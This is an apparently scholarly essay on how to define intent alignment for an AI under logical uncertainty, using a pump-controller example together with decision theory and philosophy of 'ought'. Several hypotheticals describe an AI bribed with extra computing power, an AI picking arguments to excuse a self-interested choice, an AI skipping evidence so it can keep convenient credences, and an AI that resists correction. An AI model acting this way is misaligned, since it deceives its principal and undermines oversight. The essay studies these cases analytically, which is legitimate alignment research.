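A logical inductor produces credences, but an AI also has to choose actions. The rewritten definition of alignment connects the two by comparing the expected utility of the agent's action with that of its alternatives. But the agent is a program, so which action it takes is a fact about a computation. If the pump AI's program is going to install Controller Y, then "the AI installs X" is mathematically false, like a statement that gets a digit of π wrong. Philosophers call questions about what would follow from such a statement "counterpossible," and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor's conditional credences give sensible answers to them.

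### Actions the agent never takes

Suppose an agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill each day. It uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected payoff of each bill conditional on taking it, then takes the bill with the higher estimate. The agent might take the $5 bill every day forever.

This can happen because traders can make conditional bets, which lapse if the condition is false. A trader might start with most of the money in the market and bet each day that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. The trader has enough money to set both prices, and the agent goes by the prices, so it takes the five. The trader's bet about the five is correct and its bet about the ten lapses, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The market can still satisfy the logical induction criterion, because nobody can profit from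 correcting a mistake about something that never happens. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) cites this kind of failure as a reason not to base a theory of choice on maximizing expected utility under an inductor's probabilities.

The usual fix is forced exploration, which makes the agent take the other bill on a small fraction of days. Bets about the ten then sometimes pay out, the misleading trader loses its money, and the agent learns to take the ten on ordinary days. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those days as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary days. *Embedded Agency* suggests a rule under which an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one.

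An agent that explores sometimes does what it believes is worse. Suppose the pump AI faces 1,000 choices like the original one, where X has an expected value of 0 and Y is worth 50, and it explores in 1% of them. It will install X about ten times, at an expected loss of 500 to the principal. Under the belief-relative definition, all of these choices are misaligned unless what the AI learns from them makes up for the loss. So the AI may need to violate the definition to have reliable expectations about its alternatives.

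Exploration can also mislead an agent, because an action may have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a policy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants someone who would never steal. The interviewer can't foresee a rare, random theft and may not hold it against the agent, so exploration makes stealing look profitable.

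For example, suppose the agent also receives $100 times the probability that its inductor assigned to its taking the five. If it reliably took the five, it would get about $105 a day. But the inductor can't predict the days of exploration, so each day's bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and the ten always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take the ten and ends up with about $10 a day.

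An agent that has to predict its own actions can have trouble learning even about the actions it does take. AIXI is an idealized agent, which no computer could run, that considers every computable environment and favors simple ones. It treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, so it can always evaluate what a different action would do. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version that instead predicts its actions and observations together as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, in a simple environment where the reward always equals the action (0 or 1), this agent's reward predictions never become reliable for some sequences of actions. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 solves this for deterministic environments, but the question remains open for random ones. The result is a worst case,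 and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

### The five-and-ten problem

Replacing credences with proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. In the version of the problem in *Embedded Agency*, the agent and its world are short programs that can refer to each other's code:

- The world pays $5 if the agent takes the five and $10 if it takes the ten.
- The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the five, it gets x, and if it takes the ten, it gets y." If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

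If this agent searches for long enough, it takes the five, even though it seems it should take the ten, which is worth more. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0."

1. Suppose that P has a proof and the agent finds it.
2. The agent then takes the five, because x is 5 and y is 0.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true too.
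5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The reasoning so far uses only the two programs, so the agent's proof system can carry it out.
6. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
7. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

The argument relies mainly on Löb's theorem. Levine emphasizes that the theorem concerns what a proof system can prove about itself, rather than what we believe about the system from outside. The same theorem shows that two copies of FairBot will cooperate, so self-fulfilling proofs are not always harmful. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof in step 7 can be than the proof in step 5. An answer would help determine how long an agent has to search before it is at risk.

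The agent can still be misled if we remove its preference for the five when it finds a suitable proof. If it instead searches for short proofs first and acts on whatever it finds, it takes the ten, because it is easy to prove what each bill pays. But if we replace the world with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the misleading proof can be the shortest one. Uncertainty doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. An agent that expects to take the other action only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits may avoid that action because it associates the action with being broken.

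*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an adversary could also give the agent a misleading proof. It describes a remedy in which the agent defies any proof that it will take a particular action. If the agent found a proof that it would take the five, it would take the ten, so a sound proof system can't contain such a proof that the agent could find. This resembles forced exploration but sacrifices less, because an agent with a sound proof system never actually has to defy a proof.

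The agent that takes the five is troubling for the definition of alignment because it believes nothing false. P is true, and the agent chooses the action that pays more according to P, so it seems to meet the belief-relative definition while costing its principal $5. Giving it more true statements wouldn't necessarily help, because "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10" are both true when it takes the five.

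A definition that compares an action with its alternatives must therefore specify what each alternative would have led to. *Embedded Agency* observes that this is easy for someone outside the problem, because anyone who describes a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can imagine a different agent in its place. An assessor could specify the utilities U_a this way, but the verdict would then depend on where the assessor drew the line between the agent and the world, as well as on what the agent believed.

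### Rivals that keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the comparison. Their agents face a series of decisions and receive a reward between 0 and 1 for each option they take, and the theory assigns no reward to the options they don't take.

They argue that comparing what an agent earned with what its other options would have paid can favor the wrong behavior. In one example, an agent takes option A with probability p. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets 3/4, but B would have paid 1. An agent that always takes B gets 1/4, and A would have paid the same. The agent that always takes B therefore has no regret, even though it earns a third as much as the agent that always takes A.

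Their own criterion uses promises. In each round t, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as e_t, and then receives r_t. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward h_t. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** As the number of rounds grows, the average of e_t − r_t must not stay above any positive number.
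- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendation. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, its record so far, which is the sum of r_t − h_t over the tests, must fall without limit.

In other words, an agent can go on ignoring a rival that promises more only if the rival keeps breaking its promises.

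This solves a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the rewards are rescaled so that the ten is worth 1 and the five is worth 0.5. An agent that always takes the five and estimates 0.5 does not overestimate, but the hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" predicts a higher reward every day. Every test of this hypothesis yields exactly 1, so its record stays at 0. The agent may therefore reject it only finitely many times, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 1. To avoid overestimating, the agent must take the ten almost every day.

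The criterion also works for logical uncertainty. Suppose that each round the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and the value of a new, remote binary digit of π. If no fast program can predict the digits better than chance, the agent learns to take the sure 0.6. If the sure reward is only 0.4, a hypothesis that predicts 0.49 from the digit underestimates the average reward, so the agent learns to take the digit.

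Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has lost everything can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, which keeps failed tests from affecting the long-run average. The algorithm needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and they prove that some extra time is necessary.

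These tests are a form of forced exploration, with the same danger. Some hypothesis will promise a reward of 1 for installing a type of controller that has wrecked every pump so far. As long as the agent's estimates are below 1, it has to keep testing that hypothesis forever, though more and more rarely. The failures can have a negligible effect on the long-run average reward, but a principal with one irreplaceable pump can't recover from even one.

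Like the logical induction criterion, Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion ignores changes to finitely many rounds, so it doesn't constrain any particular choice. They accept this limitation. They say no theory can tell us in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, so they settle for agents that learn over time. They leave open whether a modified criterion would also make an agent's estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are.

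### The lowest error a fast program can achieve

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, deals only with estimates, but comes closer to identifying the correct one. Suppose a car passes with the plate number 7614829, and a friend bets you at 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You can't test whether it's prime in your head, but you know that a random number of this size is prime with probability about 1/15.8, and you can check that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Those checks raise the probability by factors of 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 0.24. (Kosoy rounds more roughly and gets 0.22.) The bet is worth taking if the probability is above 1/11, so you take it, but you lose because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

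Kosoy judges an estimate such as 0.24 by its average squared error over a distribution of questions. Suppose 24% of the numbers that pass your checks are prime. If you estimate 0.24 for each of them, your average squared error is 0.24 × 0.76² + 0.76 × 0.24², or about 0.18. Estimating 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, and estimating 0 gives 0.24. If you can't tell the numbers apart, no estimate has a lower average error than the true frequency.

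In the general definition, k measures the size of the questions, and there is a probability distribution over questions for each k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time algorithm P is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time algorithm Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k.

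The license plate is a good example for a person doing mental arithmetic but not for a computer, which can test primality in polynomial time, so its optimal estimate would be 0 or 1. Cryptography provides better examples. Suppose someone scrambles a random secret string with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, some of them hide a yes-or-no fact about the secret so well that no fast program can guess it noticeably better than chance. The optimal estimate is then 1/2, even if the scrambled string determines the answer.

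Optimal estimators don't exist for every problem unless designers can supply extra information in advance. But Kosoy shows that one can get an estimator that is optimal in a somewhat looser sense if a program can quickly generate random questions, each with an answer that is right on average. The estimator tests all sufficiently short programs on a batch of these questions and uses the one with the lowest squared error. The pump AI would struggle to generate questions with answers for φ, because the direct way to get an answer for even one controller is to run it for N steps.

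The difference between any two optimal estimators for the same problem becomes small on average. Logical inductors have no comparable guarantee while questions are still unsettled. But the guarantee for optimal estimators applies only to the average over many questions, not to each question. An estimator could give 7614829 a probability of 0.99 and still be optimal, as long as its estimates for other plates were sensible.

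The right estimate also depends on the distribution. If we treat the pump's program as a random draw from one supplier's controllers, the best fast estimate for φ might be 0.97, and the AI should install X. If we treat it as a random draw from all controllers that run for that long, the best fast estimate might be 0.90, and the AI should install Y. The AI's beliefs about the program don't determine which distribution to use.

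Kosoy also has a theorem about conditional estimates, which could help with actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose it is hard for fast programs to detect when a condition is false, so the optimal estimate of its probability stays well above 0. Estimates conditional on it are then nearly unique on average, even counting the questions where the condition is false. By analogy, an agent could sensibly ask what would happen if it installed X, provided no quick calculation would show that it was going to install Y. It would lose this guarantee once it could easily predict its own choice. Kosoy's later theory of agents within their environment, infra-Bayesian physicalism, departs much further from standard models, and Wyeth and Hutter treat it as out of scope.

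### Estimates that arguments can revise

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by giving an argument, without a track record or a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) tries to make this kind of reasoning precise. Its main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we have no information about how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, we can presume that they are independent and multiply their probabilities. This predicts about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N, and therefore infinitely many in total.

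Further arguments can revise the estimate. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. A correction can also overturn an estimate. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. If there are no arguments, it returns a default. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that it should have:

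- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and likewise for multiples.
- A proof that a quantity is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps its estimate at 0 or above.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

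They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

Christiano and colleagues use a small circuit to show how assuming independence can distort an estimate. The circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of two gates is on. If we treat the gates as independent and give each a 3/8 chance of being on, we estimate the probability of a 1 as 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the gates share an input and are highly correlated. A good estimator would lower its estimate when given an argument that the gates are correlated, but it's hard to write general rules for combining such arguments. Their best attempt often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

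Even with a perfect estimator, a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. An AI that wanted to install X for its own reasons could therefore possibly justify doing so by choosing which arguments to look for.

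For the pump, suppose that φ is false only if a long queue and a delayed reset occur together. The AI estimates the probability of a long queue as 0.1 and of a delayed reset as 0.2. Assuming these are independent, it gives φ a probability of 0.98 and should install X. It then notices that a delayed reset makes queues longer, so the probability of a long queue given a delay is 0.5. The probability of φ falls to 0.90, and the AI should install Y. A logical inductor would not automatically make this revision. According to Christiano and colleagues, it would come to trust such arguments only after they had made good predictions.

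Later work from their organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), looks for ways to test estimators. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. In 2025 ARC took up a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks. This goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle: for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some method of analyzing a network's structure does at least as well as running the network on random inputs, on average over random networks with that architecture.

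*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for simple networks with random weights. The method approximates the distribution of values in each layer in turn, tracking the averages, the correlations between pairs and, if the computing budget allows, relationships among larger groups. For sufficiently wide networks and small error tolerances, it needs about 1/n as much computing time as sampling, where n is the number of units in a layer. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. It did especially well at estimating the probabilities of rare events, which matters for an AI that fails only in unusual cases. But the theorem averages over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee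 a good estimate for a particular trained network.

### Applying the theories to one choice

| Theory | Does it settle a single choice? | Does it name one correct estimate? | Does it cover choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | No, finitely many changes make no difference | Only in the limit, for questions the axioms settle | No |
| Bounded inductive rationality | No, for the same reason | No, and estimates can stay too low | Yes, over a long series |
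| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | No, the guarantee is an average over questions | Nearly, on average, once someone picks a distribution | No |
| Heuristic estimators | Only with a given estimator, set of arguments and rule for choosing | One for each set of arguments | No |

A satisfactory heuristic estimator, if someone found one, would be the most useful of these for judging the pump AI's single decision. An assessor would still have to decide which arguments to give it. If the assessor used only the arguments that the AI had found, the AI could excuse a bad choice by not looking hard. Using every valid argument would mean including the proof of φ, so the estimate would be 1 regardless of what the AI could have worked out in time.

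## Should the agent be judged by its credences or by the logical truth?

An assessor who considers only the arguments that the pump AI has found comes close to applying the credence standard, while one who considers every valid argument applies the truth standard. Moral philosophers disagree in a similar way about ordinary facts. In the objective sense of "ought," what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not, while in the subjective sense it depends on what the person knows or believes.

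### Ten miners and two shafts

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses an example from the philosopher Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a flood is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft it is, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block one shaft, all the water goes into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and one miner drowns.

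| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Rescuers who think the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft should block neither. Blocking a shaft would be better only if they were more than 90% sure that the miners were in it.

In the objective sense, however, they ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. They don't know which one that is, but they know that blocking neither is objectively wrong. G. E. Moore held that we may be justified in calling an action right if it is probably the best one. This can't justify the rescuers in blocking neither shaft, because that has no chance of being the best action. Kolodny and MacFarlane think that Moore's suggestion would also wrongly justify a driver in speeding through a blind intersection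 on a country road. There is very probably no other car, so speeding through is very probably the best option in light of all the facts, but the driver still shouldn't do it. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. The two cases differ in how bad the worst outcome is, which a ranking doesn't capture.

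The missing information could also be mathematical. Suppose a computer-controlled lift took the miners to one of the shafts. The rescuers have the lift's program and a record of every button the miners pressed, which together imply where the miners are. But working through the program would take a day, and the water will arrive in an hour. The rescuers' credences are the same as before, and they should still block neither shaft, even though they know in advance that this is not aligned under the truth standard, which requires blocking the shaft the miners are in.

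This is a strong argument for the credence standard. Rescuers who block neither shaft are doing their best for the miners, whether they lack a fact that nobody recorded or a calculation that nobody has finished. Under the credence standard, neither the missing fact nor the missing calculation counts against their motives, which is how Christiano wanted to separate trying from succeeding.

Not everyone accepts the intuition behind the example. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, discusses Frank Jackson's version, in which a doctor can prescribe a drug that will relieve a patient's minor skin complaint, or choose between two others without knowing which will cure the patient and which will kill him. Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure and insisted that the right action is the one that would in fact be best. Mason disagrees with Feldman but concedes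 that the example alone is not an argument.

The example does show that the usual definitions of "ought" are unclear about logic. Kolodny and MacFarlane define the subjective "ought" by what is best "in light of what S knows," where S is the person choosing. The rescuers know the lift's program and the buttons pressed, which together imply the miners' location, but they don't know the location itself. The truth standard therefore agrees with the subjective "ought" about the weather and with the objective "ought" about mathematics.

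### What an adviser would recommend

Kolodny and MacFarlane don't think the subjective "ought" is enough either. Suppose an adviser who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" depended only on the rescuers' information, the adviser would be wrong, because the rescuers had already found the best choice given what they knew. But the adviser seems to be right, and seems to be disagreeing with the rescuers.

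If the adviser is using the objective "ought" and the rescuers the subjective one, they would be talking past each other. Two senses would also not be enough, because in another version the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows more about how water flows. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and all the water will go into shaft B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and one miner will drown, wherever the miners are. The adviser recommends blocking A, which is not the best choice given either the rescuers' information or all the facts.

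The lift could also have an adviser like this, such as someone who had run half the program. Kolodny and MacFarlane themselves propose revising the logic of "if." On their account, the rescuers can accept that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if the miners are in B, without concluding that they ought to block one of the two.

The adviser is a problem for the credence standard only if a definition of alignment has to answer the adviser's question of what to do. A principal who has a proof of φ is right to tell the pump AI to install X, but that doesn't show the AI was failing to serve the principal when it preferred Y. The principal learns more about the AI's motives by seeing whether it switches to X after checking the proof.

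### Why logical mistakes might be different

The truth standard excuses an AI for not knowing the weather but not for missing a theorem, so its defenders need a reason to treat the two differently. The principal's interest in results doesn't provide one, because both kinds of ignorance can lead to worse results. If φ is true, the principal gets 100 from X and only 50 from Y, whatever the AI's excuse. The principal also loses out when the AI guesses wrong about the weather. A concern for results therefore supports judging the AI by all the facts rather than by the truth standard.

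A better reason is that the AI's evidence already settles the matter. Declan Smithies develops this idea in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), which argues that ideal rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters. Richard Foley had objected that if logical omniscience is an ideal we can approach, then so is knowing every empirical fact, which nobody thinks rationality requires.

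Smithies answers with an example from David Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly bear cub is close by and that being near a cub is dangerous, but she fails to connect the two facts. Cherry also knows about the danger, but not that Kelly is near a cub. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that if we removed every mistake like Kelly's, we would arrive at logical omniscience. Cherry still would not know where the cub is, because her ignorance does not come from a mistake in reasoning.

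Smithies adds a thought experiment about a deceptive demon. If the demon makes you see things that aren't there, you can be badly wrong about your surroundings and still be rational, but if it makes contradictions seem true, it has damaged your rationality.

The argument is convincing for inferences as short as Kelly's, but weaker for φ, which the pump AI could establish only with a long proof or an enormous computation. Kelly overlooked an easy step, while the AI may have taken every step it had time for. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that standard Bayesian theory assumes everything is instantly accessible to the agent. Schwarz would like a more realistic model to drop this assumption, but is unsure whether one can.

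Smithies grants that no human can be logically omniscient but denies that this makes omniscience a bad ideal. A chef ought to make delicious food even if the chef can't, since, in Christensen's words, "we need not grade on effort."

Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, takes the opposite view about results, arguing that we ought to do only what we can do. You can't beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, even though some sequence of moves you are free to play would win the game. Much of what you lack is mathematical knowledge, because the rules of chess determine which positions are winning. A supporter of the truth standard could reply that it requires the pump AI only to install X, which the AI can easily do. That is true, but an AI that can't tell whether φ is true can meet the standard only by luck.

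Smithies's own account gives a reason not to use the truth standard for intent alignment. Smithies distinguishes a "thin" sense of "ought," which sets an ideal, from a "thick" one, which makes praise and blame appropriate and depends on what the agent is capable of. Suppose you have proved a fairly complex theorem, checked the proof several times, and are offered a bet of your house against a nickel that the proof is correct. You should take the bet by the ideal standard, because the theorem is certain, but decline it by the ordinary standard, because you sometimes make mistakes. If intent alignment concerns motives, as it does for Christiano, the ordinary standard seems to apply.

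Smithies also denies that having credences closer to the truth always brings an agent closer to the ideal. Given a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all too complicated for you to tell apart better than chance, you should have a credence of 0.5 in each. Someone who guessed, and happened to be confident in the right 50, would have more accurate credences but would have reasoned worse. Actions work similarly. A squash player who has just lost badly would ideally shake the winner's hand, but one angry enough to lash out with the racket should leave the court at once. For an AI that can't settle φ in time, installing Y is like leaving the court.

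In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Mattias Skipper denies that even ideal rationality requires logical omniscience. Skipper describes Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician who writes down a flawless proof and then learns that somebody slipped her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning. Skipper argues that it would be dogmatic of her to stay certain of the theorem, even if she in fact never makes mistakes, since she can't be sure of that.

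Suppose the pump AI finds a correct proof of φ, and its engineers then report a memory fault that has probably corrupted 60% of its recent proofs. If a corrupted proof is no evidence either way, the AI's credence in φ should be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94, and it should install Y. Smithies agrees that a fallible reasoner should lose confidence, but holds that an ideal one should think its proof is probably flawed and the theorem is certainly true. Skipper replies that such a reasoner would have to believe it had reached the truth by luck. The truth standard requires the AI to install X despite the engineers' report. An AI that generally behaved this way would be very hard to correct.

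### Checking as a waste of effort

Under the truth standard, an agent is also misaligned if it checks anything that its evidence already implies. Suppose that the pump AI can check φ reliably, but doing so reduces the value to the principal by 1. With a credence of 0.9 in φ, it expects to install X with probability 0.9 and Y otherwise, so checking is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 94. Installing Y at once is worth 50 and installing X at once is worth 0, so the AI should check. Under the truth standard, checking is worth 99 and installing X at once is worth 100, so the AI is misaligned if it checks. Elga and Rayo's Watson had the same problem with the note that contained the answer to the logic puzzle.

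Mason makes a more general point about standards based on full rationality. A fully rational agent would never be in many of the situations that real agents face, so it may not make sense to ask what it would do there. For example, a logically omniscient AI would never have to decide how much testing a program needs.

An agent's beliefs also differ from what those beliefs imply. Jago argues in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* that we shouldn't attribute a belief to agents whose cognitive limits prevent them from assenting to it. Otherwise, a student who knows the axioms of a theory would believe all its theorems. Jago calls the consequences of an agent's judgments its "commitments," which set an upper limit on what it believes.

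Judging an AI by its commitments works badly if its beliefs conflict. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so an AI that believed one contradiction would be committed to every claim and its negation. Jago therefore uses a weaker notion of consequence, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. A supporter of the truth standard could instead count only accurate observations as evidence, since these can't contradict each other. But someone other than the AI would then have to decide which of its observations were accurate.

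### Judging the goal instead of the choice

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls an agent "impact aligned" if it doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad or dangerous. He calls it "intent aligned" if its behavioral objective has an optimal policy that would be impact aligned. This definition doesn't compare the agent's options. The behavioral objective is the goal that the agent appears to pursue or, more formally, the goal that an observer would recover using perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior. The optimal policy is how the agent would behave if it never made mistakes.

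Suppose the pump AI's behavioral objective is to get the principal the best pump. An agent that pursued this goal without mistakes would install X, and nobody would object. The AI is therefore intent-aligned, even if it installs Y. It would still be intent-aligned if it had made a mathematical error and installed a controller that failed. Hubinger treats such errors as failures of a separate property, capability robustness, which an agent has if it performs well on its behavioral objective even in unfamiliar situations. An agent with both intent alignment and capability robustness is impact-aligned.

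This definition differs from the truth standard, which would count the AI as misaligned for installing Y. Both rely on an imagined agent that makes no logical mistakes, but Hubinger uses it to test a goal, while the truth standard uses it to test a choice. Once we know the goal, the AI's credences don't affect the verdict.

The agent's credences still matter for identifying its goal. Suppose an overconfident AI installs a series of controllers and they all fail, as their program text implied they would. An observer who assumes the AI understood the programs will infer that it wants broken pumps. The optimal policy for that goal is dangerous, so the AI counts as misaligned because of a mathematical error. To recover its real goal, the observer has to know what it believed about the programs. Under Hubinger's definition, then, whether a given behavioral objective is aligned doesn't depend on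 the AI's beliefs, but identifying that objective requires knowing them.

One commenter on Hubinger's post finds it far from clear what perfect inverse reinforcement learning is. The commenter also imagines a researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. This researcher seems intent-aligned, so by Hubinger's account the researcher must lack capability robustness, but the commenter can't see in what sense that is true.

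Hubinger's definition is also stricter about goals than Christiano's. Another commenter gives the example of a robot that wants to beat you at chess. A weak robot may just play good moves, while a stronger one might work out how to drug your tea. Hubinger's definition refers to the optimal policy, so the weak robot is not intent-aligned either, even if it will never think of drugging you.

### The lucky agent and the careful one

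Now suppose that the supplier of Controller X offers the AI extra computing power, which is useless to the principal, if it installs X. Three AIs face the choice, and φ is true:

| AI | Credence in φ | Choice | Credence standard | Truth standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | Y, because it is better for the principal in expectation | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Bribed | 0.9 | X, for the computing power | Misaligned | Aligned |
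| Bribed and confident | 0.97 | X, for the computing power | Aligned | Aligned |

The truth standard reverses the correct verdicts on the first two AIs. The bribed AI expected to cost the principal 50 and was lucky that φ was true. The credence standard judges both correctly but misses the third AI, whose private interest happens to favor the option it thinks best for the principal. Hubinger's definition could identify both bribed AIs if an observer had enough information about their behavior to infer their goals.

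The truth standard's mistake doesn't average out over many choices. Suppose the careful AI and the bribed AI each choose controllers for 100 sites. The new controller would be safe at 90 of them, but neither AI can tell which. The careful AI always installs the old design, which is the better choice only at the 10 sites where the new controller would fail. Under the truth standard, it is aligned in only 10 choices, but the principal gets 100 × 50 = 5,000. The bribed AI always installs the new controller and counts as aligned in 90 choices, but the principal gets 90 × 100 − 10 × 900 = 0.

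A supporter of the truth standard could measure how much value an AI loses instead of counting its wrong choices. The best possible total is 90 × 100 + 10 × 50 = 9,500, so the careful AI loses 4,500 and the bribed AI loses 9,500. This ranks them correctly. But suppose a third AI can tell exactly which controllers are safe and installs the old design everywhere because that design's supplier pays better. It also loses 4,500, so it gets the same score as the careful AI.

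### Absurd credences

The credence standard also has a serious weakness, which is that it can count an AI as aligned however bad the reasons for its beliefs are. Suppose an AI is certain that X is safe because the text of its program has an odd number of characters. By this standard, the AI is aligned if it installs X. It would be aligned in installing Y instead if it were certain, for an equally bad reason, that X would fail. For any option, someone could invent credences that make it the best one for the principal. Mason objects to ethical theories based on an agent's actual beliefs because "these beliefs could be crazy."

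An AI with incoherent credences can pass the test whichever option it picks. Suppose it has a credence of 0.97 in φ and 0.10 in "not φ." If we calculate the value of X from its credence in φ, we get 1000 × 0.97 − 900 = 70, and it should install X. If we use its credence in "not φ," we get 100 − 1000 × 0.10 = 0, and it should install Y.

Requiring credences to be coherent in simple cases would exclude this example, because the credences in φ and "not φ" would have to add up to 1. The requirement can't cover every obvious step, since by Elga and Rayo's chain argument it would then cover long proofs too, so someone has to decide which cases are simple. Jaakko Hintikka suggested measuring logical competence by how deeply a sentence can nest expressions like "for every" and "there is" before the agent may misjudge it. Jago objects that competence is uneven, since a logician may prove a complex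 theorem and then have trouble deriving a corollary that counts as simpler on Hintikka's measure. The measure also requires the agent to recognize every logical truth that depends only on "and," "or" and "not," however long.

A requirement of this kind brings a little competence back into the definition, but an agent may need that competence to have beliefs at all. Jago starts from Daniel Dennett's view that we attribute beliefs to agents to predict what they will do, assuming they are fairly rational. If an AI acts on its credence of 0.97 at one moment and on its credence of 0.10 at the next, there may be no fact about whether it expects the pump to work. However, requiring coherence in simple cases doesn't solve the problem of the AI that counts characters, because a credence of 0.01 in φ can be just as coherent as one of 0.99 unless the simple cases settle φ.

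Calibration is a more demanding requirement. An AI is calibrated if, for example, about 97% of the statements it gives a credence of 0.97 are true. Requiring calibration would exclude an AI that based its credences on counting characters, if that method did badly over many programs. But it would also exclude a well-meaning AI that was consistently overconfident in its own proofs, even though Christiano's assistant is allowed to be bad at mathematics. A calibration requirement therefore makes intent alignment depend on ability.

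Calibration doesn't require much ability, either. Suppose the 10 unsafe controllers all have an error on the first page of their programs. An AI that reads none of the programs and has a credence of 0.9 that each controller is safe is perfectly calibrated. It installs the old design everywhere and earns the principal 5,000, when it could have earned 9,500 by glancing at each program. If it avoids reading them to keep a convenient credence, it has a bad motive that we couldn't detect from its calibration.

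Mason's solution is to use the beliefs and probabilities that a reasonable agent would have, meaning one that is "rational enough" without exceptional powers. This works fairly well for doctors, because we know roughly what to expect of them. It is harder to apply to an AI that can prove theorems no engineer could prove but miss an error that a student would catch.

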